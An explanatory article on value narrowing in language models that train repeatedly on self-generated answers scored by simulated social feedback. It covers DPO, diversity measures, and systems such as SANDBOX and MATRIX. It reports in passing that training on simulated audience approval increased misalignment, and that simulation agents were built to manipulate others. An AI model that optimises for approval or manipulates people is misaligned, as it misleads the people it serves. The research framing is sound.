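# Value narrowing over repeated self-training on simulated social feedback

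## The training loop and how a range of values is measured

Value narrowing occurs when a language model, trained over repeated rounds on its own output, comes to express fewer of the value positions it expressed at the start. It is a possible side effect of such training. Developers usually build a language model, a program that continues text, in two stages. In pretraining, the program learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In post-training, it learns how an assistant should answer from a much smaller set of chosen examples. People once wrote and rated most of those examples, but models now do much of that work. Lambert (2025) notes in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in most popular datasets for one common family of methods, a strong model picks the winning and losing answers.

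The feedback can also come from simulated people. Suppose a model is given a dilemma about a man whose elderly neighbour plays the radio loudly every evening because he is losing his hearing. The man wants to know whether to complain to the landlord. The model writes eight answers. Five advise the man to knock on the door first, two advise a letter to the landlord, and one advises him to put up with the noise. Copies of the model then play the neighbour, the landlord and the family upstairs, and each writes a reaction to each answer. A judge turns the reactions into scores and keeps the three highest-scoring answers. The model trains on those three, along with the highest-scoring answers to thousands of other dilemmas. The changed model then receives a new batch of dilemmas, and the process repeats.

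One pass through this loop is a round, also called a cycle, generation or iteration. The reactions are simulated social feedback, meaning ratings, remarks or consequences that models produce while playing other people. The judge, which can be the same model, a simulated audience or a fixed rule, scores the answers and so determines what the model trains on. Selection means keeping some answers and dropping the rest. Training is a kind of copying, because the model learns to produce more of whatever remains. If all three of the best answers advise knocking first, advice to write a letter or be patient disappears from the training data for this dilemma after a single round, although nobody decided against it. A value here is a stable tendency in what a model endorses or chooses, which researchers infer from its answers to many questions. The term implies nothing about inner experience.

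The basic loop also works without a simulated social setting. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter model write four answers to each prompt and score each one from 0 to 5 against a written list of criteria. The model scored every answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for training and discarded ties. The first model's judgments yielded 3,964 pairs for training the second, and the second model's yielded 6,942 for the third. On an instruction-following leaderboard, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% for the first model to 15.38% for the second and 20.44% for the third. Yuan and colleagues tested how well the models followed instructions and how closely their scores matched human rankings, but not whether the range of opinions in the answers changed.

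### Copying answers and preferring answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simpler way to train on the answers a judge has kept. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. SFT takes an example answer and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that each token of that answer becomes a little more probable. It doesn't mark any answer as bad. If 70 of 100 examples advise knocking first and 30 advise the letter, a perfect learner will give the two pieces of advice in the same proportion. Its range of advice would narrow only as much as the judge had already narrowed the examples.

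Lambert describes rejection sampling, the usual way of combining a judge with SFT. The developer has the model write many answers per prompt (successful runs have used 10 to 30 or more), scores them, and runs SFT on the top ones. The selection rule can determine which prompts stay in the training data. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, keeping the best answer to every prompt retains all five prompts, whereas keeping the five best answers overall takes two from one prompt and none from another, so one prompt drops out.

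Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method (DPO for short) that trains on pairs instead. Each pair holds an answer that the judge preferred, $y_w$, and one that it rejected, $y_l$. Training lowers this quantity:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy (the reference model), and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss penalizes moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues note that this penalty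 helps preserve variety, since a model trained without it tends to collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

How much restraint remains depends heavily on $\beta$. In the theory behind DPO, the ideal model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$ and rescales the results. If a judge picks answer A over answer B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the theory gives a score difference of about 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value that Yuan and colleagues used, the ideal model multiplies the reference odds of A over B by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A fairly mild preference in the judge can therefore become near certainty in the model. Real runs need not get that far (Yuan and colleagues stopped training early, based on validation tests), but the method pushes the model in this direction.

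DPO also acts only on the gap between the two answers' probabilities. Lambert points out that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one further, and that the lost probability may go to answers that appear in no pair. In the radio example, training on a comparison between knocking and writing a letter could make some third piece of advice more common. Lambert adds that how much this matters in practice is not well known.

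Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how faithfully these methods copy opinions. They took US survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers, and built eleven training sets in which one group's answers made up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the examples. They then trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on these sets. On questions that the training covered, a majority in the data became a larger majority in the model's answers, both after SFT alone and after SFT followed by DPO, so real SFT does not copy a 70/30 mixture perfectly. This also happened when the researchers compared full answer distributions and not only each model's most probable answer.

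### What carries over between rounds

Each round of the loop can start from the weights that the previous round produced (continued training) or from the original weights (restarted training). In restarted training, only the data carries over between rounds. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) used both designs in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* and gave an algorithm for each. In their restarted version, model five is the original model fine-tuned on text from model four. In their continued version, they produced model five by applying DPO to model four, with model four's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. Yuan and colleagues used continued training from the first DPO round onward.

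Under restarted training, a tendency survives a round only if the current data shows it strongly enough to teach it again; otherwise the model reverts to its original habits. Under continued training, a shift from round two is still in the weights at round six unless something removes it, and how easily that happens depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues began with eleven versions of one model whose party leanings ran from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. A second stage of SFT on roughly balanced data brought all eleven close to even. DPO on balanced data left them near where they had started, and the most extreme versions needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to return to the middle. A loop that repeatedly runs DPO on the same weights therefore tends to keep shifts from earlier rounds.

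### Narrowing and amplification

A model's values can change over such rounds in two ways that are easy to confuse. Narrowing means the model expresses a smaller variety of positions, wherever the average position lies. Amplification means the average position moves further in the direction it already leaned.

The most common measure of variety is Shannon entropy. For each possible answer with share $p$, multiply $p$ by $\log_2(1/p)$, and add up the results. Entropy is zero when every answer is the same. On a question with four options, it peaks at 2 bits, when each option gets a quarter of the answers. If a model's answers to such a question go from shares of 40/30/20/10 to 70/20/8/2 after some rounds of training, the entropy falls from about 1.85 bits to about 1.23. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of answers, which here falls from 3.6 to 2.3. If the options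 also form a scale from 1 to 4, the average moves from 2.0 to 1.42, further below the midpoint of 2.5. Entropy measures the loss of variety but not this shift in the average.

Other cases pull the two apart. The table gives the average, the spread (the standard deviation) and the entropy for a few distributions.

| Distribution of answers | Average | Spread | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25/50/25 on a three-point scale | 2.0 | 0.71 | 1.50 |
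| 10/80/10 on the same scale | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| 50/0/50 on the same scale | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25/50/25 on points 4, 5 and 6 of a seven-point scale | 5.0 | 0.71 | 1.50 |
| 25/50/25 on points 5, 6 and 7 of that scale | 6.0 | 0.71 | 1.50 |

Going from 25/50/25 to 10/80/10 is pure narrowing, because the average stays the same while fewer answers fall at the outer positions. The seven-point example shows pure amplification, because the average moves from 5 to 6, further from the midpoint of 4, while the variety stays the same. Strong amplification on a bounded scale eventually forces narrowing too, because the average can reach 7 only if every answer is a 7. Going from 25/50/25 to 50/0/50 lowers the entropy by a third but increases the spread, because the middle answers have moved to the two ends. Unlike entropy, spread depends on the order of the options, so it is worth computing both.

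Measuring amplification also requires a baseline, and studies choose different ones. Roe and colleagues scored the strength of a trait in each model on a 100-point scale and compared every round with the seed model, in which they had first planted the trait. They counted a run as amplifying if the score rose by at least 15 points at the fourth cycle or later, a threshold set to exceed their scoring noise. Liu and colleagues compared the model's answers with the mixture in its training data. If that data is milder than the model, the model can end up more extreme than its data but no more extreme than it was a round earlier.

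### Reading variety from answers

All of these figures require many answers to the same question and a way to identify the position each answer takes. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) did this with everyday dilemmas much like the one about the radio. The researchers turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 scenarios, each with two opposing courses of action, and asked ten people per scenario which they preferred. They then drew 20 free-form answers per scenario from each of 25 models and used another model to match every answer to one of the two actions. Where people split about evenly, more than 91% of a single model's answers still favored the same action on average. Small samples inflate this kind of figure somewhat (20 flips of a fair coin put about 59% on the more common side on average), but far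 too little to explain 91%. The researchers had told the models to commit to one action, so the result describes firm advice and not the hedged answers a chatbot may give by default.

In the same study, the models' ratings of their own dispositions predicted their advice poorly, which is a reason to prefer dilemmas to questionnaires. Many models endorsed thinking before acting but then often recommended the impulsive option.

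Entropy needs no human data, but other measures compare the model's distribution of answers with a human one. Total variation distance adds up the differences in share, option by option, and halves the sum, so that 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The distance between 40/30/20/10 and 70/20/8/2 is 0.30. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann et al., 2025) rescaled this distance over 20 datasets of human answers so that 100 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than giving every option an equal share. If people answer 40/30/20/10, an equal split is only 0.20 away, so a model that answers 70/20/8/2 would score minus 50 on that question. The best of 45 models scored 40.80 over the whole benchmark, and ten scored below zero. Instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, raised scores on questions where people mostly agree and lowered them where people differ.

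Total variation, like entropy, ignores the order of the options, so shifting a tenth of the answers from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as much as shifting them to "strongly disagree". The Wasserstein distance accounts for order by weighting each shift by how far along the scale it goes. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) combines it with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which treats the options as unordered, in a score that weights the two equally. None of these distances can distinguish narrowing from amplification on its own, because a model can be far from people either because it has fewer opinions or because it has different ones.

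Residents of a simulated town of 100 could disagree because they differ from one another or because each answers at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked the same simulated person the same survey question 50 times, using GPT-4o at a standard randomness setting. In 57 of the 100 combinations of person and question, all 50 answers were identical. Each simulated resident therefore has almost no variation of its own, so nearly all the disagreement has to come from differences between the personas.

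Jang and colleagues found a second gap, between the distribution of answers a model states for a population and the one it produces by simulating people. The distributions it stated in a single call were 0.22 away from real survey results in total variation, while the pooled answers of 100 simulated people were 0.46 away. The second figure is the relevant one for a training loop, which collects answers one at a time. Hu and colleagues asked their instruction-tuned models to state percentages, so their scores measure what a model can describe and probably overstate how closely the answers it would put into its own training set would match real ones.

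### Why varied wording does not show varied values

Three answers to the radio dilemma might read "knock on his door first", "have a friendly word before anything else" and "start with a chat, neighbour to neighbour". They give the same advice in different words. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) separates diversity of form, meaning vocabulary and sentence structure, from diversity of content. Measures of form can also disagree with each other, so a researcher who measured only vocabulary could conclude that models are more diverse than people. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested used a more varied vocabulary than human journalists (entropy of up to 4.88, against 4.73), but every model used a narrower range of sentence constructions (3.22 to 3.28, against 3.34).

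The usual remedy is to compare meanings with an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists runs from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for lists that point the same way. This similarity depends mostly on topic. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested how well embedding models find arguments for or against a given claim. For the best model without extra training, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Special training cut this to 2% on the same kind of data, but on other data the model then retrieved more arguments that took the requested side and missed the topic. "Knock on his door" and "do not knock, write to the landlord" would therefore probably get a high similarity score. A model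 could lose every dissenting answer over several rounds of training while the average similarity of its answers barely changed.

Embeddings can also make the opposite error and suggest sameness where ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models were converging on an "artificial hivemind", partly because many answers to the same prompt had a cosine similarity above 0.8. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to one prompt pass that mark even when they express clearly different ideas. The original comparison had used answers to unrelated prompts, which typically score about 0.11, whereas answers to one prompt with different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72. The stricter test still found some sameness, since the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often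 as the pairs with different ideas. For a study of repeated training, the round-zero model's answers to the same prompts are a natural baseline.

Labelling the content directly avoids the embedding problem. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read 750 metaphors about time and note what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23, but some models had answered with several metaphors, and among the answers that gave only one it fell to 1.86. To compare opinions, Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, has a model extract from each response the statements that someone could agree or disagree with, leaving out facts, procedural advice and polite filler, and then measures the distances between them. Human checkers judged 98.2% of a sample of the extractions accurate. This removes differences of format, but the distances still come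 from an embedding model, so opposing statements on one topic may still look alike. For values, it seems safer to map every answer to a position, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did, and count the positions.

### Conceptual diversity in aligned models

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, NAACL 2025) examines whether simulated people differ from one another as real people do, and whether alignment changes that. Alignment here means post-training on preference judgments from people or another model. The researchers compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. In most pairs, one model had been fine-tuned only on instructions, and the other had also been aligned.

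In the first task, 150 simulated people each named the colour that best fits a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", twice for each of 199 words. For each word, this shows how far apart one person's two choices are and how far apart different people's choices are. The two distances are about equal if everyone draws on the same notion of the word's colour, but if people hold different notions, each person is fairly consistent while the group varies more. The diversity score is the average gap between the two distances, divided by √2, so a population of clones scores near zero however randomly each clone answers. Real people scored 15.82, and no model came near that.

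The second task asked which of two things is more similar to a third (is a finch more like a whale or a penguin?), for ten animals and ten US politicians. A statistical clustering model estimated the probability that a population holds more than one concept of each item. For people, this probability was 0.69 for politicians and 0.43 for animals. Most models were well below the human level, though a few non-aligned ones reached it. Unlike people, the models generally did not disagree more about politicians than about animals.

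Alignment lowered the scores in both tasks, by an estimated 0.495 on the colour measure and 0.079 on the probability of multiple concepts. Both effects were statistically significant. The colour effect looks small beside the gap of many points between people and every model. Alignment did not always reduce diversity in the Gemma family.

Murthy and colleagues also tried to restore variety by raising the randomness of the models' sampling and by adding context to the prompt. Changing the prompt helped more than raising randomness, but scrambled or irrelevant text added more variety than descriptions of a person's age, job and home town. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) also reports that, in the similarity task, two simulated people picked at random agreed about as often as two real people do, or less often, yet the clustering found almost no distinct concepts among them.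 The variation in the models' answers was mostly noise and did not reflect groups of like-minded people.

How far this applies to training loops is debatable. The researchers dropped the non-aligned Llama model from both tasks because it gave so many invalid answers, and it belonged to the only pair whose alignment had used human preferences. The remaining direct comparisons all involve feedback from models, as a self-training loop does. But they cover a single stage of training, small models, and associations with colours and animals, which are not values in the ordinary sense. Jang and colleagues measured how far the answers of one model family, OLMo-2, were from distributions that the prompt had asked it to reproduce, at each stage of post-training. The distance grew from 0.236 before post-training to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after a final stage of reinforcement learning.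 This makes it less likely that the loss of variety is specific to Murthy and colleagues' pairs, although reproducing a stated distribution doesn't involve values either.

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found some evidence against narrowing. It measured the variety of arguments that models gave in connection with particular values, before and after alignment, and for most models the variety fell only slightly or stayed about the same. On one of the two datasets, the aligned version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model gave slightly more varied arguments. The paper measured variety by how far the text could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses well. This measure responds to repeated wording, so a set of arguments could keep the same score even if nearly all of them came to favour one side.

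## Producing training data from simulated social scenes

The radio dilemma leaves open how a developer would get models to play the neighbour and the landlord and turn their reactions into training data. Two systems from 2024 did this in different ways. In SANDBOX, a hundred simulated people rate one another's answers. In MATRIX, a single model acts out what would happen if someone followed its advice. Both teams trained a model on the results, but neither tested what happens over repeated rounds of simulation and training. Later systems use much the same parts.

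### A hundred agents on a grid

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, placed 100 agents on a 10 by 10 grid, each a language model with its own memory of the questions it had already answered. They ran three such societies, one each on GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. For topics, they took 9,662 contested or risky questions, such as how to steal from a cash register without getting caught, from a dataset that Anthropic had published for training AI assistants.

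Each question starts an exchange between one agent and some of the others:

1. The agent drafts an answer. If its memory holds a sufficiently similar question, the program puts the old answer into the prompt, so that the agent stays consistent with itself.
2. The draft goes to a subset of the other agents, either close by on the grid or further away. Each one rates the draft from 1 to 7 for how well it fits "shared social values", which the prompt spells out as being harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful. It also rates how much it would like to keep talking to the first agent, and gives a written reason for each rating.
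3. The first agent rewrites its draft in the light of these comments. The new version goes into its memory and constrains its later answers.
4. An observer (ChatGPT, without a memory) rates both the draft and the revision.

The simulation ends when the product of the average alignment and engagement ratings stops rising. No model's weights change during the simulation, but the answers do, and the design favours agreement. Liu, Yang and colleagues describe each stored answer as the group's view rather than one individual's, and they write that the agents' opinions grow more consistent over time. Suppose an agent drafts "write to the landlord" in the radio case and most of its peers prefer a knock on the door. The letter gets a low rating, the revision recommends knocking, and the agent's memory then makes it more likely to suggest knocking in the next dispute between neighbours.

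The recorded exchanges gave the researchers 169,000 training samples. (Their appendix counts about 42,000 in the first public release and 93,800 in the second.)

### Turning the ratings into training

The researchers used these samples to train Alpaca, an instruction-following version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA. Their method, Stable Alignment, has three stages. In the first, imitation, the model trains on groups of answers to the same question that received different ratings. In the second, self-critic, it learns through SFT to write feedback on a given answer. In the third, realignment, the prompt already contains a bad answer, and the model has to produce both the criticism and a better answer. This last stage prepares the model for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

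The first and third stages use a loss that depends on the ratings. Let $J_i$ be the SFT loss on answer $i$, which is high when the model gives that answer a low probability, and let $r_i$ be the answer's rating. For a group of answers to one question, the loss is

$$J_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_{i \neq \text{best}} \max\{J_{\text{best}} - J_i + (r_{\text{best}} - r_i)\,M,\ 0\}$$

where $M$ is a constant and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. The researchers recommend a $\lambda$ of 0.2 and three lower-rated answers per group. The first term is ordinary SFT on the top-rated answer. The second penalizes every other answer until the model finds it sufficiently less probable than the top one, and the required gap grows with the difference in ratings. If the raters give 7 to knocking on the door, 5 to the letter and 2 to putting up with the noise, the loss on the letter has to be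 at least $2M$ above the loss on knocking, and the loss on patience at least $5M$ above it.

The letter therefore loses probability even though 5 out of 7 is a respectable rating. If two answers tie for the top rating, the formula treats one as the best and penalizes the other whenever the model gives it a higher probability. The penalty vanishes once the gap is wide enough, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling slightly as the gap grows, so this part of the loss is less likely to drive a mild preference to near certainty. The published pseudocode differs slightly from the formula because it averages the gaps across the group before applying the cutoff at zero. As a result, a terrible answer that is already very improbable can cancel the penalty on a decent one.

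The table shows the main results. The first two columns give human ratings of alignment, from 1 to 10, for answers to 200 test questions and to a harder version that adds a bad answer to each question as a lure. The other two columns give the share of items on which the model favoured the moral action (Moral Stories) or the true statement (TruthfulQA).

| Model | Test questions | With lure | Moral Stories | TruthfulQA |
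|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.49 | 2.52 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Alpaca + SFT on simulated data | 6.31 | 3.49 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| DPO on simulated data | 6.54 | 5.83 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Stable Alignment, stage 1 only | 6.43 | 6.27 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 6.56 | 6.59 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| All three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

The full method came close to ChatGPT. On the questions with a lure, the imitation stage brought most of the gain over Alpaca, and realignment then added about twice as much as it did on the plain test questions. None of these tests can detect narrowing, because two have a designated right answer and in the other two the raters judged one answer at a time. A model that gave the same well-liked advice in every neighbour dispute would not score lower for it on any of them.

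### One model in every role

*Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes MATRIX, a system meant to let a language model improve without help from a stronger one. A monopolylogue is a play in which one performer takes all the parts, and in MATRIX one language model plays every part. The model first answers the user's question, then invents characters for the scene that the answer would set off. One character is the user, whose actions are the steps of the answer. The others are people with a stake in what happens, and the prompt asks for a mix of ordinary workers, managers, government staff and civilians. Objects such as a calculator or a bank also get a role, with a state that actions can change.

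The same model also acts as referee, which the researchers call the social modulator. It keeps a record of the scene, rejects actions that are impossible or contradict earlier events, and reports each action only to characters who could plausibly notice it. After every accepted action, it notes any harm that might follow. The scene ends when no character has anything left to do, or when the user's character departs too far from the logic of the story. The experiments allowed at most four roles and 12 interactions. When the scene ends, the referee summarizes the consequences, and the model uses the summary to criticize and rewrite its first answer.

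In the researchers' example, the question is how to steal money from a bank, and the first answer describes armed robbery, card skimming and online fraud. The simulated characters are a robber, a bank employee and a policeman. The referee notes lost savings, distressed employees and possible deaths, and these notes are used to revise the answer.

Simulating a scene for every question is slow. One 7-billion-parameter model took about 342 seconds per answer with the simulation and 3.5 without it. Pang and colleagues therefore had the model produce revised answers to 6,000 helpful and 6,000 harmful requests, added dialogues from the simulations, and used the whole set for supervised fine-tuning. The tuned model answers at roughly normal speed. They started from versions of Wizard-Vicuna, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, that its developers had deliberately left without safety training.

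In the human test, 35 volunteers each compared answers to 25 questions, giving 875 ratings, and they preferred the 13-billion-parameter model's answers to GPT-4's. All the questions came from categories of harmful requests, so the result covers turning down bad requests, not handling contested values. Answer length may also have affected the ratings. Asked how to burn a car to destroy evidence, GPT-4 replied with a one-line refusal, while the larger MATRIX model wrote several paragraphs on the legal and environmental risks. Pang and colleagues also compared their 30-billion-parameter model with their own re-creation of Stable Alignment on Anthropic's questions, and it won 80% of comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge. The re-creation is probably weaker than the original, since it drew its peer ratings from the untrained base model and used plain SFT.

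Pang and colleagues also prove a theorem that compares MATRIX with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes its answers against a written list of principles. They treat the acceptable answers as a fixed set $\mathcal{O}^+$ and call one method better than another if, for every question $q$, its output $o$ has at least as high a probability $P(o \in \mathcal{O}^+ \mid q)$ of being acceptable. The proof assumes that revising with all the critiques works at least as well as revising with any single one, and it lets the number of interactions grow without limit, so it gives only loose support to scenes of 12 interactions. Their definition does not penalize narrowing, because a method that gave the same acceptable answer to a question every time would reach a probability of 1, the best possible result.

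### Where the reactions come from

Pang and colleagues attribute the simulation's success to "activating the knowledge about societal norms already inherent in LLMs", not to adding knowledge. The base model's pretraining data presumably included a great deal about bank robberies and their victims, but the model used none of it in its first answer. Acting out the scene led it to use that material in its second answer.

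The feedback therefore reflects the model's own prior, meaning its tendencies before the training, and adds no new information about society. A simulated reaction depends on the model's weights, the prompt and chance. If the model underestimates how much people who are losing their hearing dislike a confrontation at the door, every neighbour it plays will tend to share the mistake. Simulating a thousand neighbours would average out the chance variation but not the mistake. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods that need little human labelling, lists simulated social interaction under "environment feedback", which it defines as a signal from an existing environment and not from a trained model. That definition fits a robot bumping into a wall, but not SANDBOX and MATRIX, where the environment is itself a trained model.

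Some outside information enters the training data. People wrote many of the questions, and the researchers chose which values to put in the raters' prompts. In SANDBOX, the agents were much larger models than the one being trained, so their ratings gave it new information, but that information came from OpenAI's training rather than the views of a society. In one SANDBOX experiment, training on data from a single simulated agent raised the alignment rating on the test questions from 5.49 to 7.22, and training on data from the full society raised it to 7.35. One agent was therefore enough for about 93% of the gain, which suggests that interaction between agents contributed little to it. Interaction mattered more for resistance to toxic prompts, where the score rose from 10.6 to 11.5 with one agent and to 13.7 with the society.

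Agents may also learn little from one another even when a scene offers evidence. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether models can work out the unwritten rules of a place by watching what others do and punish. Fine-tuning on exercises about norms raised the rate of joint success, the paper's stricter measure, from 0% to 13.7% at best, but the models' guesses about the rules still barely changed when they saw what other agents did. If that holds more widely, adding characters to a scene would produce more samples of the same prior and little social learning.

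A model's prior can differ from its first answer, though, so training on the prior need not amplify the model's initial leaning. Pang and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter model on ambiguous questions that invite a stereotyped reply. After training, its share of correct, unstereotyped answers rose from 42% to 46% on questions about gender, from 34% to 48% on age and from 44% to 50% on race. These are modest gains from a low base, but they go against the model's initial leaning.

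### What the designers did about narrowing

Liu, Yang and colleagues kept LLaMA, the model they meant to train, out of the simulated societies, and gave model collapse as the reason. Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and then of quality, when models train repeatedly on model-generated data. The precaution stops LLaMA from learning from its own text, but the answers were still model-generated. They all came from three related OpenAI models, so LLaMA could not learn from the simulation any range of opinion those models lacked. Collapse also usually takes several rounds to show, and this system had one.

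The researchers also concluded, in an appendix, that their data was more diverse than the data behind Alpaca and than Anthropic's comparison data. Their evidence is a chart of the main verbs in the instructions and the objects of those verbs, and they report no diversity score. The chart can show that the instructions cover many tasks, but it doesn't cover the answers, so a dataset that recommended knocking on the other person's door first in every dispute between neighbours could produce the same chart.

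Their ethics statement warns that simulations with publicly available models "might predominantly reflect mainstream value judgments", and suggests using models trained on data from underrepresented communities to capture those communities' judgments. They also list the assumption of fixed social norms as a limitation. They did not test either point, and another of their experiments suggests that the benchmarks would not have helped them do so, because the scores are probably insensitive to which agents make up the simulated society. Scores hardly moved when the researchers used only agents without reward-model training (7.31 against 7.35 on the test questions).

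Pang and colleagues credit the variety of roles for part of their success. Answers were harmless more often when scenes had more characters. With more than four interactions, the revised answers won more than 70% of comparisons, compared with slightly more than half with a single interaction. They did not measure whether the characters held different views. In the bank example, two of the six notes on possible harm are identical.

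Neither team ran a second round of training, but Pang and colleagues came closest by running the simulator again on the tuned model, without training on the results. The tuned 30-billion-parameter model beat the original in 93.3% of comparisons, and in 95.6% when it answered after a further simulation. The effect of the further simulation depended on the training data. When the researchers had trained only on answers to harmful requests, the tuned model won 89.3% of comparisons on its own but only 21.4% after a further simulation. Adding helpful answers, but still leaving out simulation dialogues, raised the second figure to 63.3%. A likely reason is that a model trained on refusals becomes worse at playing roles such as a robber. These results suggest that, in a repeated loop, one round of training can damage the simulator that the next round needs.

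### When one model writes both sides

Simulated scenes may also differ from dealings between real people, who can't read each other's minds. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, tested this with social tasks in which each character has a private goal, such as buying a chair for $80 from someone who asks $100. In one condition, a single model was given both goals and wrote the whole conversation. In another, two copies of the model each played one character and were given only that character's goal. In a third, each copy was also given the other character's private information.

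With GPT-4 as the judge, the characters reached their goals significantly more often when one model wrote the whole conversation than when separate copies played the characters, and human readers found the single writer's conversations more natural. In the bargaining task, the characters closed a deal in 94% of conversations with the single writer and 30% with the separate copies. Letting the copies see each other's goals didn't close this gap, since the single writer's characters were also more agreeable. In a task about finding a shared acquaintance, a character named the right person about 13% of the way into the conversation on average with the single writer, and 39% of the way in with the separate copies, because they had to ask.

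The flaw carries over into training. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 conversations by a single writer. When separate copies of the model bargained with each other, they reached a deal 30% of the time before tuning and 93% after. The tuned model had apparently learned to agree rather than to negotiate, and it barely improved on the acquaintance task, where it needed to find things out. Outcomes narrowed in the previous section's sense, with the entropy of deal or no deal falling from 0.88 bits to 0.37. However, training reversed the separate copies' initial lean towards walking away rather than amplifying it. The experiment had no human baseline for bargaining, so it can't show which deal rate is closer to real life.

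Zhou and colleagues count MATRIX among the simulations whose characters share too much knowledge. This is only partly fair, since its referee doesn't tell characters about actions they could not have noticed. But one model still invents all the characters, plays them and decides what is possible. SANDBOX seems less prone to this problem, because its agents have separate memories and mostly comment on answers, which gives them no private goal to hide.

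### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Later systems have extended this approach to games, households, negotiations and the approval of simulated audiences. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), training on such approval increased misalignment in nine cases out of ten. Many systems still train only once. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), the Kimi-K2 model played a cooperation game 10,000 times in simulation, and the researchers used SFT to teach its reasoning to the smaller Qwen3-14B. Before training, Qwen3-14B had earned a joint payoff of 25 out of 150, against 127 for Kimi-K2. The researchers deliberately narrowed the training data by removing all reasoning that was retaliatory or considered only outcomes. The data therefore includes no player who answers betrayal with betrayal, although that is a familiar and defensible strategy in repeated games.

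*LUDIUS* (2026) trains a model for a household robot in a single pass over data that includes generated social scenes. In one scene, the robot knows that when its owner asks it to "serve them something", he wants it to check whether he means food or drink. The right behaviour depends mostly on the owner's stated wishes, which are part of the scene, and much less on the model's assumptions about what people generally want.

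Two systems from 2026 do repeat the loop of simulation and training. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulated 250 agents in a simplified New York. The 150 "blue" agents tried to reach a destination, while the 100 "red" agents tried to talk them into detours past advertising billboards. All started as the same 4-billion-parameter model. After each simulation, the researchers labelled the recorded behaviour as desirable or undesirable and had a larger model expand it to 3,600 desirable and 1,500 undesirable examples. They trained on these with Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which learns from individually labelled examples rather than pairs, then ran the simulation again with the updated agents. They did this ten times, replacing the previous round's data each time.

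The share of blue agents that reached their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3% in the tenth round, but 70.7% still ended up at a billboard in the eighth round, which had the fewest such detours. Part of the feedback doesn't depend on the model's prior, because the map, not a model, determines whether an agent has passed a billboard. The larger model's additions probably reintroduce some of that prior. Sinha and colleagues measured success, caution and efficiency, but not whether the agents' strategies or values became more alike. Measuring this would also require reliable labels. When three language models scored how easily an agent was manipulated, their agreement was only 0.204 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.648 for how purposefully it had moved.

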